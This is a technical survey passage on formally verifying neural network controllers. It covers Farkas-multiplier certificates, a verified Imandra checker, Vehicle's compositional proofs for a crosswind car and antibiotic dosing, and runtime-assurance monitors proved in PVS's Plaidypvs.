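Adding the left-hand sides gives (x − 0.5) + (y − 0.5) + (1 − x − y) = 0. But the first term is at least zero, the second is greater than zero and the third is zero, so their sum is greater than zero. This is a contradiction, so y cannot be greater than 0.5.

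In general, we can multiply each equation by any number and each inequality by any non-negative number, then add them up. If the variables cancel and leave something impossible, such as −0.1 ≥ 0, the system has no solution. The list of multipliers is therefore a certificate that no solution exists, and by Farkas' lemma, every system of linear equations and inequalities without a solution has such a certificate. In the example, all three multipliers are 1.

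Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search. Gokavarapu gives a checker for systems written entirely as inequalities. It checks that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel exactly and that the constant that remains gives a contradiction. The numbers are fractions, so there is no rounding. Gokavarapu also proves that a system with d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The example has two variables and uses three non-zero multipliers.

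Marabou needs multipliers for every case, so its certificate is a tree. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, developed this format. Each branch point records a split, usually on whether a ReLU's input is positive, and each end of a branch holds the multipliers for one case. For the claim that y never reaches 0.6, the tree has one split and two ends:

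```
Is 2x - 1 positive?

  No:   x <= 0.5 and y = x
        (0.5 - x) + (y - 0.6) + (x - y) = -0.1

  Yes:  x >= 0.5 and y = 1 - x
        (x - 0.5) + (y - 0.6) + (1 - x - y) = -0.1
```

Both sums would have to be at least zero if y could reach 0.6, but both are −0.1.

Marabou stores multipliers only for the equations. The checker adds up the equations with these multipliers, then sets each variable to whichever of its bounds makes the total largest. In the second case, 1 − x − y is largest when x = 0.5 and y = 0.6, where it equals −0.1, so it can never be zero. Small errors in the multipliers don't invalidate the proof as long as the largest total is still negative.

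### A verified checker and its cost

The first checker for these certificates was a C++ program that had not been proved correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker and proved it correct. Imandra is both a theorem prover and a programming language, so the program they ran is the one they proved correct. The new checker calculates with exact fractions.

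Their main theorem states that if the checker accepts a certificate, no counterexample exists. The proof has three main parts:

- At the end of a branch, valid multipliers rule out any solution. This is the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, and the proof is nearly 200 lines long. The checker doesn't need the other direction, that multipliers always exist, because it only examines the ones it receives.
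- At a split, every possible solution belongs to at least one of the two cases, so the tree hasn't skipped anything. The checker also confirms that each ReLU split refers to a ReLU that is really in the network.
- By induction, the result extends from the ends of the branches to the whole tree.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two networks, one that predicts collisions between vehicles on curved paths and one that steers a robot. The times are averages for each certificate:

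| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Original C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker accepted every certificate, but it took more than four times as long as the search, even though checking should be easier. The C++ checker was hundreds or thousands of times faster, so the delay comes from the implementation, not the certificates. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the causes are exact arithmetic and lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow for looking up entries. Half a minute is a short wait for a network that engineers verify once before release.

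But the tests favoured the checker. They left out 50 certificates of 5 megabytes or more, and they switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts for tightening bounds, such as the rule that if a ReLU's input is at most 3, so is its output. These rules are essential for larger networks. An earlier version of the work, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024), proved eight such rules individually, but the main theorem does not yet cover certificates that use them. Large certificates are also a problem in themselves, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making them smaller.

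### What a PVS checker would need

Desmartin and colleagues say that their work could in principle be repeated in PVS. The certificate itself would be easy to define, because it is a tree like the datatypes described earlier:

```
proof_tree: DATATYPE
BEGIN
  leaf(multipliers: list[rational]): leaf?
  branch(neuron: nat,
         inactive: proof_tree,
         active: proof_tree): branch?
END proof_tree
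```

PVS would generate the induction rule that the main proof needs. The user would then define a function `check`, which goes through the tree, and prove:

```
check_sound: THEOREM
  FORALL (q: query, t: proof_tree):
    check(q, t) IMPLIES
      NOT (EXISTS (s: assignment): solves(s, q))
```

Here `q` contains the equations, bounds and ReLUs that describe a possible counterexample, and `s` gives a value to every neuron. The proof could follow the one in Imandra, but it would probably need more guidance from the user, since Desmartin and colleagues chose Imandra partly for its automation.

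This theorem is about a list of equations, so another theorem must show that if an input makes `net` violate the property, the values of its neurons solve `q`. For the small network, any x between 0 and 1 with `net(x) >= 0.6` would give such a solution. If `check` accepts a certificate, no solution exists, so `net(x)` is below 0.6 for every x in that range. Induction on the layers could prove the second theorem for all networks made of linear layers and ReLUs. Without that theorem, a mistake in translating the network into equations could produce a valid certificate for the wrong network.

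PVS would also have to run `check` on large certificates, probably by translating `check` into Lisp. The strategy `numerical` also relies on translation into Lisp, and in both cases the translation has to be trusted. Finally, someone would need to write a program to read the network and the certificate, and a strategy to call Marabou. Marabou could remain untrusted, like Kodiak in NASA's tool for rounding errors.

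An alternative to Farkas multipliers is a certificate in the style of αβ-CROWN, which lists the bounds and slopes for each neuron and any splits. TorchLean also accepts these certificates, and Lean then repeats the calculation for each layer. A similar checker might suit PVS, because NASALib already has proved rules for interval and affine arithmetic, but a user would have to add rules for ReLU.

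### How large can the network be?

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the best guide to what verifiers can do. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the round had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones. The teams had to choose their tools' settings before seeing the final test problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, which was held in Lisbon and again compared the tools on standard hardware.

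The competition has included networks of very different sizes. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training). VGG-16, an image classifier used in some rounds, has about 138 million. Verifiers can prove only some properties of a network that large. Questions about image classifiers usually concern small changes to one picture, which leave many ReLUs stable. The ACAS Xu questions cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, so they can be difficult even though the network is much smaller.

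Checking certificates limits the size of the network further. The largest network in the Imandra tests had 137 ReLUs, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network. A PVS checker of the same kind would therefore suit small controllers with physical inputs. These are also the networks whose requirements engineers can most easily write down.

Large language models are far larger than this. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network and more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Some later models are several times larger than GPT-3.

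Their structure is also harder to verify because they use attention, which multiplies together values calculated from the input and applies exponentials. These operations cannot be split into a finite set of linear cases, so Farkas' lemma does not apply to them directly. Verifiers can enclose such functions between simpler bounds, but Desmartin and colleagues note that Marabou does not produce certificates for this kind of reasoning. George and colleagues have defined attention in Lean, so a prover can express what such a model calculates. Proving that its answers are safe would also require a mathematical definition of a safe answer, which is even harder to write than a definition of a runway's centreline in a photograph.

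## How is a proof about the network joined to a proof about the whole system?

A theorem about a network describes only the network's outputs. To show that a car stays on the road, someone must also prove that such outputs keep it there under any wind conditions and sensor behavior. This second proof concerns ordinary software and physics, so it suits an interactive prover much better than the network does.

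Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the conventional software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. Φ is the safety requirement for the whole system. ψ is the network specification, the property of the network alone that the proof about the system needs. It is then enough to prove

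ψ(N), and also that ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))) for every function f.

A network verifier proves ψ(N) automatically. In an interactive prover, a person proves that ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))) for every f, without mentioning any weights. Taking f to be N then gives Φ(W(S(N))). The earlier example with the unknown controller `climb` used the same idea.

The difficult part is choosing ψ, the property the network must satisfy. If ψ is too weak, the system can fail even though the network satisfies it. If ψ is too strong, training may never produce a network that satisfies it.

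### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues' main example comes from a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore, who verified a handwritten controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide, so it must stay within 3 metres of the centre. At each step, the controller receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position and returns a change in sideways velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres.

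Let p be the position, v the velocity, w the wind speed and c the controller's output. The model is

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + vₙ + wₙ₊₁, where vₙ = vₙ₋₁ + cₙ.

Applying the position rule to the previous step gives vₙ₋₁ = pₙ − pₙ₋₁ − wₙ. Substituting this removes the velocity:

pₙ₊₁ = 2pₙ − pₙ₋₁ + cₙ + (wₙ₊₁ − wₙ).

The controller has only the readings to work with. If the reading s is the position plus an error e, then p = s − e, and

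pₙ₊₁ = (cₙ + 2sₙ − sₙ₋₁) − 2eₙ + eₙ₋₁ + (wₙ₊₁ − wₙ).

The controller affects only the first bracket. The network specification is therefore that, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

|cₙ + 2sₙ − sₙ₋₁| < 1.25.

If the readings are 2 metres and then 2.5 metres, the car is drifting by half a metre per step and heading for 3 metres, which is 2sₙ − sₙ₋₁. The controller must then return a value between −4.25 and −1.75, which would bring the car to within 1.25 metres of the centre if the readings were exact and the wind steady.

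Now suppose that the last two positions were within 3 metres of the centre. The readings were then within 3.25 metres, so the specification applies. Taking the worst case for every term gives

|pₙ₊₁| < 1.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.

The next position is therefore also within 3 metres. If the car starts in the middle of the road with no wind and no sideways velocity, its first two positions are within 1 metre of the centre. By induction, the car never leaves the road. This guarantee is called infinite-horizon safety because it has no time limit.

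This car doesn't need a neural network, because the formula c = sₙ₋₁ − 2sₙ makes the first bracket exactly zero. The example shows how the two proofs fit together, but gives little indication of how hard it would be to find ψ for a realistic system.

### Following the system forwards in time

Closed-loop reachability is an alternative that needs neither a network specification nor a proof by induction. A tool starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach a moment later. It repeats this step until it reaches the time limit. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to that time.

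The calculated sets are usually slightly too large, and the excess can build up. Suppose a controller halves the car's distance from the centre at every step, so p becomes p − p/2. Interval arithmetic that ignores that both terms depend on the same p turns [−1, 1] metres into [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the interval reaches almost 58 metres in each direction, although the car is within a millimetre of the centre. Reachability tools track such dependencies much better, but they still lose some accuracy at each step.

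*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 problems. In one, a car in front suddenly slows down, and the tool must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds. Another covers 20 seconds of a cart moving on a spring.

The longest time limit is 40 seconds, for a docking spacecraft. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for the same 12 problems. One tool, CORA, verified the car in about 3 seconds of computing but could not settle the docking problem. Its simulations looked stable, but the set it calculated grew out of control.

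These tools are automatic and also find failures. CORA took less than 3 seconds to show that an aircraft controller violates its requirement. But a proof that covers only 5 seconds of driving is a weak guarantee for a car that someone will drive for hours. Engineers could extend the guarantee by showing that the car always returns to its set of starting states, but that is again a proof by induction.

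### One specification for three tools

The training program, the verifier and the interactive prover must all use the same network specification. If engineers write it separately for each, nothing guarantees that the three versions agree.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) describes a language and compiler meant to solve this problem. A user writes the specification once, and the compiler turns it into a penalty for training, a set of queries for the network verifier Marabou and a file for the prover.

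The translation is less trivial than it sounds, because networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale. The car's network receives z = (x + 4)/8 instead of a reading x in metres, so readings from −3.25 to 3.25 become numbers from 0.09375 to 0.90625. One way to violate the specification is c + 2x₀ − x₁ ≥ 1.25, where x₀ is the current reading and x₁ the previous one. For Marabou, Vehicle rewrites this as

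c + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≥ 5.25.

The two conditions are equivalent, but only the first is clearly about a road, so someone who wrote the second by hand could easily make a mistake that no reviewer would notice. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two conditions the embedding gap.

The 2026 version of Vehicle exports to four provers: Agda, Rocq (the new name for Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in all four. None of the exported files contains the network's weights:

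| Prover | The network | Marabou's result | Can look up the stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | A function with no definition | A lemma that Vehicle confirms | Yes |
| Rocq | A function with no definition | An axiom | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | A parameter of a locale | An assumption of the locale | No |
| Imandra | A function with a hidden definition | An axiom | No |

A locale is a named group of parameters and assumptions, much like a PVS theory with an ASSUMING clause. The lookup in the last column uses a file that records the result and a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone replaces the network, the hash no longer matches, which makes it harder to reuse an old result for a retrained network. The hash check does not verify Marabou's reasoning.

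The proof therefore depends on Vehicle as well as Marabou being correct. Daggitt and colleagues argue that the risk of a mismatch is low because Vehicle's language is small, but their appendix gives some reason for doubt. The Agda file scales a reading as (x + 4)/8, while the Rocq file, as printed, has x + 4/8, or x + 0.5. Without the brackets, the scaled readings range from −2.75 to 3.75 instead of 0.09375 to 0.90625, so the Rocq axiom mostly covers inputs that Marabou never checked. Rocq cannot detect the error because it accepts axioms without proof.

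### What an export to PVS could look like

PVS is not among Vehicle's targets. The following sketch, which nobody appears to have implemented, shows what an exported file and the main step of the proof might look like:

```
crosswind [controller: [real, real -> real]]: THEORY
BEGIN
  ASSUMING
    s, s0: VAR real
    safe: ASSUMPTION
      abs(s) <= 3.25 AND abs(s0) <= 3.25 IMPLIES
        abs(controller(s, s0) + 2 * s - s0) < 1.25
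  ENDASSUMING

  step: LEMMA
    FORALL (p, p0, e, e0, shift: real):
      abs(p) <= 3 AND abs(p0) <= 3 AND
      abs(e) <= 0.25 AND abs(e0) <= 0.25 AND
      abs(shift) <= 1
      IMPLIES
        abs(2 * p - p0 + controller(p + e, p0 + e0)
            + shift) < 3
END crosswind
```

Here `s` and `p` are the current reading and position, and `s0` and `p0` are the previous ones. For simplicity, `controller` stands for the network together with the scaling of its inputs. The lemma is the calculation above. Its proof should be short, because only linear arithmetic remains once the user applies `safe` to the two readings.

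To apply the lemma to the real car, a user would import the theory with a symbol that stands for the network. They could settle the resulting TCC for `safe` with an axiom that records Marabou's result, or with an oracle like the one for MetiTarski. If they did neither, PVS would still list the TCC as unproved, so the missing step would at least be visible.

Another option is to declare the network as an uninterpreted function of a predicate subtype:

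```
controller: {c: [real, real -> real] |
  FORALL (s, s0: real):
    abs(s) <= 3.25 AND abs(s0) <= 3.25 IMPLIES
      abs(c(s, s0) + 2 * s - s0) < 1.25}
```

This is more convenient in proofs. As with `climb`, PVS would generate an existence TCC, which the user can prove with the function that returns `s0 - 2 * s`. However, the declaration does not show that a claim about a particular network comes from outside PVS.

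Either way, the user would have to trust PVS, Vehicle's translation and Marabou's answer. They would also have to trust that the network on board behaves like the one Marabou analysed, despite rounding. A certificate checker proved correct in PVS could remove the need to trust Marabou, but only if the network's definition were also in PVS.

The programming effort needed to add a PVS export to Vehicle looks modest. Each of the four existing exports took fewer than a thousand lines of code inside Vehicle, plus a supporting library in the prover. A PVS export could reuse the parts of Vehicle that handle training and verification, which come to about 64,000 lines.

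### Doses of an antibiotic

The crosswind model moves in separate steps, but many physical quantities change continuously. Daggitt and colleagues' other case is a device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network calculates each dose from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

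After a single dose D, the standard model gives the concentration at time t as

C(t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ describe how quickly the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. With the values in the exported file, kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5 and V = 10, the peak comes after about 0.25 units of time and its height is about 0.0415D.

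The network specification requires the current concentration plus the peak concentration from the new dose to stay at or below the limit of 30. If the current concentration is 20, the dose can be at most about 240.

The proof that this is enough assumes that every earlier dose has passed its peak before the next one. From then on, what remains of the earlier doses can only decrease, and the new dose cannot add more than its peak. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

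The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. Vehicle cannot handle irrational numbers, so it works with rounded bounds on the two exponentials, and the Rocq proof shows that the true values lie within those bounds. In PVS, NASALib's calculus library and its strategies for bounding real expressions would probably provide much of what this proof needs.

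Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and verified it with Marabou. They had to adapt the specification because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities. For concentrations between 99% and 100% of the limit, the exported axioms require only that the dose be less than 0.001. Another axiom requires every dose to be greater than zero.

Taken literally, these axioms do not imply the theorem, because any positive dose takes a concentration of exactly 30 over the limit. The excess is at most about 0.00004, too small for a patient to notice, and a slightly lower limit in the network specification would remove it. But a prover would have rejected the join between the two proofs if it had checked it.

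The theorem also concerns only overdoses. A device that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it, and the patient could die of the infection.

### Deriving the network specification

In both cases so far, a person had to work out ψ. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that derives ψ from an existing safety proof. The proof is in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. It is about a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are safe in each situation and leaves the choice among them open.

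Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a simple car. Its position p must stay above zero, and its controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any velocity for which p + Tv > 0. If the car is at 10 metres and T is 2 seconds, the controller may choose any velocity above −5 metres per second.

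The position is positive when the controller outputs a velocity v and would still be positive T seconds later, so it is positive throughout the interval. By induction, the car is always safe. The network specification is therefore that, for every p above zero, the network must output a v for which p + Tv is also above zero.

In general, the specification requires that in every situation the safety proof covers, the network choose an action that the envelope allows. Teuber and colleagues proved that a network meeting this condition inherits the envelope's infinite-horizon guarantee. Daggitt and colleagues object that Teuber and colleagues joined the two proofs on paper, so no program checked that they fitted together.

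Realistic specifications contain products and squares, as in the formula for braking distance, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that replaces these terms with linear bounds, runs an ordinary verifier, and then checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

They tested it on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The system uses a different network depending on its previous advice, and each has 270 ReLUs. For another aircraft in level flight, and leaving aside "clear of conflict", the results were:

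| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Four stronger versions of these | Unsafe | 3.66 to 4.89 h | 5,259 to 11,323 |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close 6 seconds after the reversal. Two safe networks do not make the whole system safe, because its next piece of advice can switch it to one of the other six networks. Even the two safe networks failed when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

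### A simulator that disagreed with its specification

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a published challenge problem about highway driving, in which a network decides whether a car following another should brake, keep its speed or accelerate. Their envelope compares where the two cars would stop. Suppose both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the car behind is travelling at 30 metres per second and the one in front at 20. The car behind needs 90 metres to stop and the one in front needs 40, so the car behind must start braking while the gap is still more than 50 metres plus the length of a car. If it waits another second at the same speed, it needs 30 metres more.

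They proved the envelope safe for trips of any length. When they turned to the networks, they found that the simulator used for training did not match the written specification:

- In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15.
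- The specification allows for weak brakes, but the simulator always gave the car full braking power.
- Cars in front rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn what to do when they did.

Prebet and colleagues corrected the action settings and trained a new network. The verifier found 14,917 regions with counterexamples, and simulations starting from them produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. The network's car also crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs of a separate test, in which it had weak brakes and the car in front made an emergency stop.

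They then trained another network in traffic where cars often braked hard. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with emergency stops, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with counterexamples, and simulations from these led to thousands of crashes. This is strong evidence that verification can find failures that ordinary testing misses.

A few of the crashes were caused by the simulator, which calculates motion in short time steps. In 221 cases, the car crashed in simulation even when it braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared when the steps were shorter. In almost all of these cases, though, the network's own choice still led to a crash.

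### Replacing the camera network

The decomposition needs a specification of the network, but no one can write one for a network that interprets camera images. Researchers have instead replaced that network in the proof with an abstraction, a simpler description of what the network might output.

Take the aircraft that estimates its distance from the runway's centreline. Suppose that at each step the steering removes half of the estimated distance. If the true distance is x and the estimate is x + e, the new distance is

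x − (x + e)/2 = x/2 − e/2.

The aircraft stays within 4 metres of the centreline if the error e never exceeds 4 metres, because 4/2 + 4/2 = 4. The safety proof thus shows how accurate the network has to be, and in this simplified case the requirement is much looser than half a metre.

*Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) derives such conditions with model checkers and uses them to monitor the network's outputs during operation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a similar idea called a perception contract. The contract must allow everything the network outputs in some range of conditions and still be strict enough to keep the system safe. Earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing.

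The proof about the system can be rigorous, but the claim that the real network stays within the abstraction is statistical because it comes from a sample of images.

Other abstractions use probabilities from the start. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates how often the network makes each error in each kind of environment. It combines these rates with a model of the controller and vehicle to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Treating environments separately avoids averaging error rates across good and bad lighting, but it requires images for every combination of environment and vehicle state.

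Small error rates also add up. If one image in a thousand breaks the 4-metre limit and the aircraft uses ten images a second, a minute of taxiing involves 600 images. The chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%,

if the errors are independent. They probably are not, because consecutive images look alike. Errors would then come in runs, which would happen less often but steer the aircraft wrong for longer.

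### Is the model of the world right?

Every result in this section depends on W, the model of the physical world. Critics can fairly object that even a rigorous proof is of little use if W is wrong.

The crosswind theorem, for example, limits how quickly the wind can change but not how strong it can become. After a hundred steps, the wind speed could be 100, and the controller would cancel it with a sideways velocity of about −100. The model allows this because it sets no limit on steering, but a real car would have left the road long before then.

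The theorem also has no margin. The worst cases add up to exactly 3 metres, so the proof would fail if the sensor error could reach 0.3 metres instead of 0.25. An engineer could add a margin by requiring a tighter bound on the network. If the bound were 1 instead of 1.25, and also held for slightly larger readings, the proof would tolerate sensor errors of up to a third of a metre.

This objection applies equally to PVS proofs about handwritten software such as DAIDALUS, which assumes that the other aircraft flies straight. Testing in a simulator does not avoid it either, because a simulator is also a model of the world, and its assumptions are often less explicit. Anyone can read the assumption that sensor errors are at most 0.25 metres and check it by measurement, whereas nobody had written down that cars in the highway simulator rarely brake hard.

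Learned components make the problem worse because the simulator used to train the network is an additional model. If it differs from the model in the proof, verification may reveal the difference, as it did in the highway example, but someone must then decide which model is wrong. Prebet and colleagues chose the proof's model because they had a written specification to follow, and they acknowledge that the simulator could be right in other cases. If both models make the same mistake, such as assuming that the road is always dry, verification will succeed and only experience on real roads can expose the mistake.

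*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes this comparison with experience in its method. It builds an abstraction of the camera network from sample runs, proves a safety guarantee for the abstraction, and then tests whether the guarantee still holds for data from the environment where the system will operate. The test can show that the abstraction no longer fits, but it needs data from the new environment, and that data may also lack rare conditions.

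## Can a system be proved safe when its learned controller is not understood?

Unlike the proofs in the previous section, a runtime assurance proof does not rely on any property of the network. A monitor lets the network stay in control only while a simpler, trusted controller could still take over safely, and switches to that controller before a safe takeover becomes impossible. Engineers prove that the monitor always switches early enough. This proof holds for any network, even a poorly trained one.

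In what control engineers call the simplex architecture, a trusted controller backs up an untrusted one. NASA's researchers call the untrusted one the advanced controller and the trusted one the reversionary controller. A monitor checks a switch condition, and the reversionary controller takes over when the condition fails.

Military aircraft already use a safety system that works without a specification of the advanced controller, which in this case is the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Nobody can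 specify what a pilot will do, but the system only had to detect an impending crash in time to prevent it.

The monitor must therefore check whether the system can still avoid a violation, not only whether one has already happened. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash.

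### Programs that include motion

To prove that a monitor acts in time, engineers need a model that covers both the monitor's decisions and the vehicle's motion. Differential dynamic logic provides one. It describes a system as a hybrid program, which users build from seven kinds of statement:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Set x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | Set x to any real number |
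| `?P` | Continue only if P is true |
| `x' = e & P` | Let x change at the rate e for any length of time, while P stays true |
| `a; b` | Run a, then b |
| `a ∪ b` | Run either a or b |
| `a*` | Run a any number of times, including zero |

For example, the following program describes a vehicle with position s and speed v, driven by a controller about which we know almost nothing:

```
(a := *; ?(0 <= a AND a <= 4); (s' = v, v' = a))*
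```

The controller picks any acceleration from 0 to 4 metres per second squared, holds it for any length of time, then picks again.

A program like this has infinitely many possible runs, and the logic has two ways to make claims about them. `[a]P` means that P is true at the end of all runs of `a`, and `⟨a⟩P` means that P is true at the end of some run. Motion can stop at any moment, so a claim about the ends of all runs also covers every moment of the motion.

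Suppose the vehicle starts at rest at position 0. Some runs take it past 100 metres, so this controller alone would not keep it away from a wall at 100 metres. But v² ≤ 8s holds after every run, and we can prove this without solving any equations. Both sides start at zero. The left side grows at the rate 2va and the right side at 8v. Since a is at most 4, 2va is never more than 8v, so the left side never exceeds the right.

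If a program contains a test that can never succeed, it has no runs, and every claim about all of its runs is trivially true. Proving that some run reaches an expected state helps catch this mistake.

### Plaidypvs

Plaidypvs, part of NASALib, adds differential dynamic logic to PVS. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) defines hybrid programs as a PVS datatype and a run as a relation between a starting state and a final state. It then proves the rules of the logic as PVS lemmas and provides strategies to apply them. Proving the rules about motion required a good deal of mathematics that PVS lacked, including the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which gives conditions under which a differential equation has exactly one solution.

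KeYmaera X, the best-known prover for this logic, instead assumes the logic's axioms in a small trusted core. Plaidypvs users have to trust PVS rather than those axioms. They also have to trust MetiTarski if they let the strategy `dl-grind` call it.

The main advantage of working in PVS is that parts of a program can stay undefined. In the vehicle example, `a := *` already allows for an unknown choice of acceleration, but in PVS the acceleration can also be an uninterpreted function of the vehicle's state whose type requires only that it never exceed 4. A lemma can also begin "for every hybrid program α" without specifying what α does. This extends the idea of the unknown controller `climb` to systems that move.

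Plaidypvs requires the solution of a differential equation to have exactly the stated rate of change at every moment, which restricts how neural networks can be modeled. If a network's output appears directly in the equation and jumps from full acceleration to none as the vehicle passes a certain point, no solution continues past that point. The model then has no runs beyond it, so a claim about all runs does not cover what happens there. For a network that chooses between a few commands, setting the acceleration in a separate step before the motion, as the example does, avoids this problem.

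### The NASA rule and its three obligations

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used Plaidypvs to prove a general rule about the simplex architecture. The whole system is one hybrid program:

```
((?M; monitored α) ∪ (?¬M; β))*
```

Here α is the advanced controller and the motion it causes, β is the same for the reversionary controller, and M is the switch condition. If M is true, α runs under the monitor; otherwise β runs. This choice then repeats.

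A real monitor checks its sensors at intervals, so something can go wrong just after a check. The monitored version of α accounts for this by checking M, setting a timer to zero and letting the motion continue for at most τ seconds before the next check.

The rule has two more conditions. S is the safety requirement, and G describes states from which the reversionary controller can keep the system safe. To prove that S is true after all runs of the system, a user has to prove three things:

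- **Safe start.** S is true at the beginning, and so is M or G.
- **Safe monitoring.** From a safe state, all runs of the monitored advanced controller end with S true and with M or G true.
- **Safe fallback.** From any state where G is true, the reversionary controller can run any number of times and S stays true.

Together, these are enough because whenever M fails, G must be true, so the reversionary controller takes over in a state it can handle. The advanced controller appears only in the monitoring obligation, and even there the proof depends only on how far and how fast the vehicle could move in τ seconds, whatever the controller decides.

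### Braking before a wall

Slagel and colleagues illustrate the rule with a vehicle that must stop before it comes too close to a wall. Suppose it starts at rest with 100 metres available. The unknown controller can accelerate it at up to 4 metres per second squared, and the brakes slow the vehicle at the same rate. The monitor checks the position and speed every half second.

The first case is a monitor that checks the vehicle continuously. From rest, the vehicle's speed at position s is at most √(8s), by the inequality proved earlier. Braking from speed v takes v²/8 metres, so stopping from position s takes at most another s metres. The vehicle can therefore start braking as late as 50 metres, where its speed is at most 20 metres per second, and still stop by 100 metres. Condition G is therefore that the position is at most 50 metres and the speed is at most 20 metres per second.

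With half a second between checks, the speed can rise by another 2 metres per second before the monitor notices anything. The last check that leaves the advanced controller in charge must therefore come when the speed could be no more than 18. From rest, the vehicle can reach that speed at

(20 − 2)² / 8 = 40.5 metres.

Beyond 40.5 metres, the monitor has to hand over to the brakes. In the worst case, a check finds the vehicle at exactly 40.5 metres and travelling at 18 metres per second, so the advanced controller keeps control and continues at full acceleration. By the next check, the vehicle has covered

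18 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 9.5 metres.

It is now at 50 metres and travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking takes 20²/8 = 50 metres, so it stops at exactly 100 metres.

In general, with L metres available and a limit of A for both acceleration and braking, the handover point is (√(AL) − Aτ)² / 2A. Slower checks use up the available distance quickly:

| Time between checks | Control passes to the brakes beyond |
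|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 50 m |
| 0.1 s | 48.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 40.5 m |
| 1 s | 32 m |
| 2 s | 18 m |
| 5 s | 0 m |

At more than 5 seconds, no handover point works, because the vehicle could already be past 50 metres at the second check. Slagel and colleagues say they discovered this limit, √(L/A), through the proof.

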